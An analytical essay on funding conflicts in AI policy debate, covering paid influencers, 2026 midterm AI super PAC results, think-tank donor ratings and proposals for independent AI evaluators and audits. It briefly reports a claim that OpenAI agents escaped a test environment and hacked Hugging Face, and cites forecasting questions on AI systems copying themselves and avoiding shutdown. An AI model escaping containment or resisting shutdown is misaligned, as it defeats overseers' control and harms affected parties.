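Who paid for a claim matters a great deal when readers have to take somebody's word for it, because a person's word is informative only if they would have said something different had the facts been different. The funding matters little when readers can check the evidence themselves. Logic textbooks call it an *ad hominem* fallacy to attack a speaker's circumstances instead of the argument, but that rule is too strong for this debate.

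Payment affects how much a reader should learn from the influencers who praised chip sales to China. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the sales are safe for the United States, then sees an influencer he trusts on military matters praise them. An unpaid influencer might post such praise 40 percent of the time if the sales are safe and 10 percent of the time if they are not, so the post should raise the reader's estimate to 80 percent. But if the influencer is paid by the click and would post the praise 90 percent of the time either way, the estimate should stay at 50 percent, even after many more such posts.

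The payment removes a reason to believe the claim, but it isn't evidence against it. Paid praise would suggest that the sales are dangerous only if sponsors were more likely to buy posts when their case was bad. That is possible, since a company with a good case may not need influencers, but it requires separate evidence.

Critics could likewise point to Coefficient's funding of Redwood Research to dismiss Redwood's work on the Hugging Face breach, including the claim that OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. This would only be an attack on the speaker. Both companies disclosed the breach, and OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to wish it had not happened, so someone who disregarded Redwood entirely would have just as much reason to believe it occurred. Coefficient's money would matter if Redwood estimated the chance of a worse breach next year, because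 readers would then be relying on the judgement of researchers Coefficient had chosen.

Sacks's charge mixes the two cases. Adelstein answered that wealthy people's belief in a risk "isn't an argument against it", and he is right about the risk itself. But few voters can assess the evidence on extinction themselves, so they rely partly on how many experts seem worried. Coefficient's funding affects how many worried experts they hear from, which is a reason to count those experts as fewer independent sources but doesn't show that the risk is zero.

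Acting against their own financial interest can also make someone more believable. By most accounts, Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares vested, so he gave up money to speak. This is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right.

Leading the Future's affiliates took money from Lonsdale, a Palantir founder, yet the campaign against Alex Bores, a New York candidate who favoured AI regulation, accused him of being too close to Palantir. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mike Levine argued that this suggested the super PAC would use any charge that might help it win. Levine may be right, but hypocrisy does not make the charge false, and voters could check Bores's employment history.

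### Did the campaigns change minds?

Pollsters that autumn asked about AI, not about who funds its critics, so their results are only indirect evidence of whether the campaigns worked. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm cited by Johnston, found that the issue's importance to the public grew more in the week after Coxon's post than in the previous year. By then, 64 percent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought it was a bad idea to build data centres rapidly. In July, Curtis (2026) had made the funding argument to conservative opponents of the buildings in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers*. In November, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across 10 states. A hidden network is unlikely to explain such a lopsided result, and the attacks on the opponents' backers evidently did not reverse it.

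The midterm elections were the first large test of this political spending, and the safety side had more money. Gage counts $72.3 million from AI-focused super PACs, with $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. It spent the most on the South Carolina Senate race, where a Democrat beat the Republican she called "Data Center Darline". Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, quotes Public First calling the results "a crushing blow" to the industry.

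Public First's results suggest that party mattered more than AI policy. Four Democrats it backed for the House won and four Republicans it backed lost, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat backed by the industry's network beat the Republican backed by Public First. Two newer groups that attacked industry-friendly candidates succeeded in all 11 of their races, but nearly all of their targets were Republicans. Gage, whose institute works on technology for progressive campaigners, warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the Democratic wave.

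High win rates are also weak evidence of persuasion. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs reached a win rate of about 92 percent by spending small sums on candidates who were certain to win. They won 10 of 18 competitive races. Similarly, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported shortly before the election that only 5 percent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future even spent $200,000 on Nathaniel Moran, who had co-sponsored a bill to require a kill switch for AI systems.

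Campaign spending had its best chance of changing results in the primaries, where party could not decide the outcome. The two big networks put $21.3 million into Bores's race. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million of that opposing him, and most of the rest presumably supported him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so the industry did not gain an ally even from its most expensive victory.

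The argument about funding may have worked best at the White House. In September, the White House shared a Pentagon account's post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Trump called fears of an AI takeover "a HOAX". But Sacks was already advising the president and could reach him without a wave of posts. Cruz is a better test of the argument, because he had spent two years investigating who paid for AI policy advice and had good reason to dismiss Coxon as a product of that network. Yet within two days of Coxon's resignation, he called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed, according to Axios' *The AI twilight zone*.

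## Ways to make funded information more trustworthy

Naming the funder is the easiest remedy for distrust. David Skaggs wanted "full disclosure" of who was behind the Horizon fellows, OpenAI's Jason Kwon wanted to know who was funding the company's critics, and Ted Cruz asked federal agencies to name the staff that outside organisations had lent them. But disclosure doesn't change the funding, so people who think the money itself is the problem want other remedies, such as more donors, contracts that limit what donors control, or money distributed by parties with no stake in the outcome.

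### Publishing the donors

In 2013 a small initiative called Transparify began grading think tanks from zero to five stars on how much they published about their funding. To earn five stars, a think tank had to publish each donor's name, the amount and the purpose, although it could keep a few donors anonymous if they supplied less than 15 percent of the money. An LSE (2017) blog post describes a category below zero stars, "deceptive", for think tanks that look open but hide major donors.

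Transparify emailed the directors of 169 think tanks in 47 countries months before it published any grades, so that they could put their donor lists online first. Dozens became more open by 2016 and only two became less so, according to CMI's *Promoting transparency among nonprofit organizations*, in which Transparify's team assesses its own work. A bad grade alone rarely changed anything. Think tanks acted when Transparify talked to them directly, or when national newspapers reported how they compared with rivals in the same country. The team had expected large donors to make openness a condition of funding, but only two small donors had begun to nudge their grantees. The small number of reversals doesn't show that openness has no drawbacks, as the team concluded, because the think tanks with the most to lose would never have published their donors.

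Transparify last updated its grades in 2018, and the Quincy Institute started a similar scheme for American think tanks in January 2025. A think tank gets one star for a public donor list, one if the list has no anonymous donors of $10,000 or more, and one for updating it every year. It gets two more stars for listing exact donation amounts, or one more for listing them in four or more ranges. Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* found that 9 of the top 50 think tanks, including Quincy, were fully transparent and 18 named no donors. By March 2026 the scheme covered 75 foreign policy think tanks, of which about 40 percent named no donors, according to Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026).

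These stars measure only openness. The Berggruen Institute is among the most transparent, though a single donor supplies its money. Epoch AI could earn five stars by Quincy's test because it publishes nearly every amount, even though it gets about 96 percent of its listed donations from Coefficient. METR has at least 17 donors but could earn at most three stars, because it publishes no amounts. Quincy's database also covers only money from governments and defence contractors, so a grant from Coefficient would not appear in it.

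Transparify also did not examine whether donors were open about their own money, according to its *What is think tank transparency?* A group like Horizon could therefore get full credit for listing $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust without readers learning whose money it was. Ratings also lapse when raters lack resources. Britain's Who Funds You? project tried to assess as many think tanks as possible from 2019 to 2024, then cut back for this reason, according to the project's *The Ratings*.

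Congress could enforce its existing disclosure form for witnesses at almost no cost. House committees ask witnesses to declare possible conflicts of interest, but many ignore the request. The Quincy Institute found that 34 percent of the think tank witnesses before the House Foreign Affairs Committee from 2021 to 2024 came from organisations that name no donors.

Medical journals have gone further than think tanks on disclosure. Since 2009 many have used a standard form on which authors list payments and other ties from the past three years. The rules have made sponsors easy to see but have not removed the bias in results towards the sponsor. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found that disclosure can even make advice worse.

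Funders have conflicts of interest too. Under Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, staff who investigate grants must list relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors whose interests overlap with their grantmaking, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team may then tell the staff member to inform the other approvers, bring in an independent reviewer or withdraw. The policy is stricter than Transformer's because it covers friendships. But a typical grant now needs approval from only one other person, so informing the other approvers can mean telling one colleague.

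The policy discourages staff from joining nonprofit boards, especially those of grantees. That rule would not cover Luke Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board, because Anthropic is a company, though staff must report any other possible conflict to the legal team. The public summary covers the private interests of staff but does not mention the donors' own stake in Anthropic, which is the conflict critics raise most.

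### More donors

Coefficient Giving's main answer to its own dominance is to recruit other donors. In its October 2025 appeal, it argued that it matters who funds a policy group, because donors affect how audiences see the group. A right-of-centre group benefits from donors who are recognisably right of centre, and a group working on European policy benefits from European donors. Coefficient also admitted that it had been slow to expand its funding of technical safety research, and said it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been funding some.

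The two arguments concern different benefits. A donor with different judgment can pay for work that Coefficient overlooked, which may make the field's information more accurate. A donor who shares a group's politics mostly changes how others see the group. A Republican office might trust a think tank more if it had a conservative donor, even if its reports stayed the same.

Many of Coefficient's top grantees want to limit the share of their budget that comes from any one donor, which makes gifts from other donors more valuable. If a group takes at most half of its budget from Good Ventures, each dollar it raises elsewhere lets it accept another dollar from Good Ventures. Coefficient has also sometimes offered formal one-for-one matches. Other donors would have had to give Epoch about $48 million, more than 21 times what they gave, to bring Coefficient's share of its listed donations down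 to half.

A limit of half is still weak, because a group funded equally by two donors scores 5,000 on the concentration index. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, notes that auditors typically worry about their independence when a single client pays 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. With a 15 percent limit, a group would need at least seven donors and its index could not exceed 1,450, below the merger guidelines' threshold of 1,800. In a field with few donors, needing seven may keep the group small.

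Counting donors can overstate a group's independence if the donors share an adviser. Suppose a group has ten donors who each give 10 percent, so its concentration index is 1,000. If seven of them follow the same adviser, 70 percent of the money depends on that adviser's judgment, and an index calculated by adviser is 5,200. Coefficient designs a separate portfolio for each donor it advises, so its clients will not all give alike. But a charity Coefficient rates poorly is unlikely to appear in any of the portfolios. The best evidence of a donor's independence is a grant to something the adviser turned down. Donor lists could also name the adviser behind each gift, which neither Transparify nor Quincy asks for.

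### Contracts that limit the funder

Epoch can't quickly find 21 times as much money elsewhere, so the terms of its grants matter more than the number of its donors. Long grants reduce the pressure to please a funder before a renewal. If grantees feel that pressure for the 12 months before each decision, they feel it all the time on one-year grants and a fifth of the time on five-year grants. Unrestricted grants also let grantees choose their own questions, which limits a donor's power to set the agenda. But the funder has to keep paying for poor work until the grant ends.

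Meta tried a stronger version when it set up its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. It put $130 million into an irrevocable trust. The trust holds the board members' contracts, and no one can end a contract without the trustees' agreement. But the first payment was meant to last six years, and the board depends on Meta for more money (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*).

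A guaranteed right to publish prevents a funder or company from burying a report. It is less useful if the company also decides what is confidential, as METR found when Anthropic redacted evidence from its November report. Brundage and colleagues recommend for AI a partial solution from financial auditing, where an auditor who cannot get enough evidence must qualify the opinion or decline to give one. A company that withholds records therefore gets a less favorable published opinion or none at all.

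Fixing the methods in advance makes it harder for researchers to choose an analysis after seeing which one gives a welcome answer. The best evidence that this works comes from medicine. A public register of clinical trials opened in the United States in 2000, and in 2005 the leading medical journals made advance registration a condition of publication. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin later counted the results of large heart trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published afterwards. Other things changed over those decades, so registration may not explain the whole drop. But these trials were publicly funded, so researchers can evidently bias results in a treatment's favor without a company paying them.

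In AI, Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to submit a plan before each evaluation and to get paid only if they followed it or justified every change. The state-run AI institutes of several countries give similar advice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to specify what they are measuring before they design a test. It also lets them adjust their prompts between runs when looking for the most a model can do, as long as they record each change. That exception is sensible because an evaluator who sticks rigidly to a plan may miss an unexpected dangerous ability. An evaluator could fix the scoring rule and the alarm threshold in advance but leave the prompts open.

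### A common pool for evaluators

Under all of these contracts, the company or the donor still chooses the evaluator. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the leading AI companies each pay 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a shared fund, which would come to between $10 million and $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them between companies. Both Koivula and Tlaie came from AI safety groups, Koivula as a fellow at the Future of Life Institute and Tlaie at SaferAI.

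The companies already spend more than this on evaluators of their own choosing. Anthropic alone expects to spend at least $200 million a year on its work with Accenture, and a company would have to spend $400 billion a year to contribute that much under the formula. The proposal also relies on the companies to join and stay. Koivula and Tlaie wanted the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to get the fund started. But the Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes developers as engaging assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves those decisions to the developers.

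Credit rating agencies offer a natural test of what changes when the party being judged starts to pay. Investors used to pay for bond ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. Moody's ratings were higher while only Moody's charged issuers, and the gap closed once S&P did too. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, but only bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating saw an increase.

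That looks like bias, but *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that issuer-paid agencies also became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults than investor-paid agencies. The paper's explanation is that paying issuers share more private information. Both findings can be true, because ratings can become slightly too generous on average and still get better at telling good bonds from bad ones. Ending issuer payment would not remove every conflict. In an experiment described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants biased their ratings towards the position of a paying investor, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors.

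AI involves a similar trade-off. METR's November team learned far more inside Anthropic than the October reviewers could from a report. Evaluators now depend on goodwill for this access, so a pooled fund would need a legal right to it.

The best direct evidence for pooled funding comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which must hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 plants, run with the state regulator. Half the plants kept hiring their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central pool and had a technical agency repeat a random sample of their readings. In the second year, the researchers also tied these auditors' pay to accuracy.

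Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Auditors in the reformed half were 80 percent less likely to do so. Auditors who worked in both halves at the same time reported more honestly in the reformed one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people. The plants then cut their pollution. Because the researchers introduced all the changes together, they can't isolate the pool's effect. The random checks may have mattered most, and they would be hard to copy for AI because no one can remeasure the risk of a catastrophe the way a second team can remeasure a factory's smoke two weeks later.

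### A compulsory levy

Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory pool, with companies legally required to pay fees into a fund whose administrator assigns the evaluators. A company could object to an evaluator's documented conflict of interest or lack of expertise, but could not choose its own evaluator. Evaluators' pay would not depend on their findings, and part of the fund would go to repeating evaluations. Such rules are becoming a practical need because Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large AI developers from 2028. Kalkar and her colleagues work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, which would probably gain from guaranteed funding.

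One of their models is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a levy, which Thomson Reuters put at $306 million for 2026. The levy pays for the inspectors, but each company still hires and pays its own auditor, so the PCAOB limits the damage from that conflict of interest without removing it. The inspections seem to have helped. After they began, investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news, as they would if they found the figures more believable.

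The levy keeps the board from depending on any one company, but not on politicians. In 2025 the board survived an attempt in Congress to abolish it, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025). The board then cut its budget for 2026. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the board, approved that budget and a levy 18 percent lower than the previous year's. The commission's chairman said the levy "functions as a tax" on public companies, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026). The commission also appointed three new members and a new chair, a retired leader of Ernst & Young, one of the firms the board inspects, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The board's budget has fallen from about $400 million in 2025 to $350 million for 2027,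 the figure given in Umesh's *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (2026).

### What independence would require of AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues give the fullest account of an independent AI auditor. Under their proposal, lead auditors would own no shares in the company they audit, and their firms would not sell it consulting. People would have to wait before moving from an AI company to an auditor, or the reverse. Auditors would declare their ties in a public register and work under standard contracts, and a body like the PCAOB could revoke their accreditation. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, requires much less.

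The proposal takes into account that few people understand these systems. It estimated that only a few hundred worked full-time on safety evaluation of the most advanced models, and many experts own shares in AI companies. So someone who recently left an AI company could do a narrow technical job on an audit but not lead it. The proposal also grades audits on four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best current practice. At level 4, which is not yet possible, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

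Brundage and colleagues don't endorse any way of paying for audits, because they found little evidence on the alternatives. They think payment by regulators or insurers deserves particular attention, since an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money. They wanted to see progress in moving away from company-paid audits by the end of 2026. With a few weeks left, the largest new arrangement is one in which Anthropic pays Accenture directly.

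### Government money

Taxpayers can fund evaluators without any donor or AI company choosing who gets the money. The strongest example is Britain's AI Security Institute, which, according to Brundage and colleagues, has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year and publishes more about its tests than other governments do. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has far fewer resources. Both have tested unreleased models, but the companies gave them access voluntarily, and public funding does not guarantee that access.

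Politicians have changed what the British and US institutes are for. Both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, and the international network of such institutes did the same that December. When Britain made the change, the government said its institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The US Commerce Department described its renamed centre as "pro-innovation". There is no sign that ministers have altered a test result, so the evidence of political pressure concerns which topics get studied. Private donors have also had their clearest effect on the choice of topics.

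Public money can also disappear faster than foundation money. In March 2025 the US government cancelled 83 percent of the programmes run by its foreign aid agency, which funded policy research in many countries. One group, Accountability Lab, lost about 60 percent of its budget in Pakistan, according to On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025).

A new Office of Technology Assessment would face the same danger, since a single new majority in Congress closed the old one. It would be cheap, as the old office cost about $22 million a year at the end, or $40 million to $50 million in today's money. Splitting its board equally between the parties would help it look neutral to whichever party is out of power. But Congress could still abolish it in an annual spending bill, so its supporters might do better to seek a multi-year budget. The office would also have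 to compete with AI companies for staff.

### Studies that opponents do together

The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry both fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution and has separate committees to choose and review its research. In the 1990s, industry critics attacked a Harvard study that had linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. The Harvard team gave its data to the institute, which reanalysed them and in 2000 confirmed the main findings. The reanalysis was persuasive because carmakers had helped to pay for it.

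Researchers who disagree can also design a study together, which psychologists call an adversarial collaboration. Daniel Kahneman found that people's daily happiness stops rising once their income passes about $75,000, while Matthew Killingsworth found that it keeps rising. In 2023 they published a joint reanalysis, with Barbara Mellers as referee. Happiness levelled off only among the unhappiest fifth of people, so each had been partly right. The method worked well in this case because both sides accepted the same data.

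In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 20 percent and the sceptics at 0.12 percent. After long discussions neither group had changed its estimate much. They did find questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change their minds, such as whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But the participants expected the answer to even one of the best questions to close only about 1 point of the 20-point gap.

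Open Philanthropy was a major funder of the institute, and a sceptic might object to that. But the study gave the sceptics' figure equal prominence, and it is harder to accuse a donor of choosing the conclusion when the report contains two. The study was also more useful to a Senate office than two separate reports, because it identified what each side would have to learn to change its mind. Such studies are slow and need opponents who are willing to work together, which is difficult to arrange after a year in which each side has investigated the other's donors.

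### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Accuracy | Perceived neutrality | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing donors | Little direct effect; readers may discount by the wrong amount | Can fall at first, even for a careful source | Ratings lapse, and donors behind donors stay hidden |
| More donors | Better if the new donors choose differently | Better with audiences that trust the new donors | Fundraising time; little gain if donors share an adviser |
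| Long, unrestricted grants and a right to publish | Probably better, but hard to measure | Little change unless readers know the terms | Funders keep paying for poor work |
| Methods fixed in advance | Better, judging by heart trials | Better with experts who check the plan | Can miss dangers that nobody expected |
| A pool or levy that assigns evaluators | Much better in Gujarat, where others could repeat the measurements | Probably better, since companies cannot choose their judge | Needs a law, and politicians can cut the budget |
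| Public funding | Depends on staff and access | Varies with the party in power | Sudden cuts and changes of agenda |
| Joint studies by opponents | Better where both sides accept the same data | Probably the largest gain, since each side has someone it trusts | Slow, and may leave the disagreement in place |
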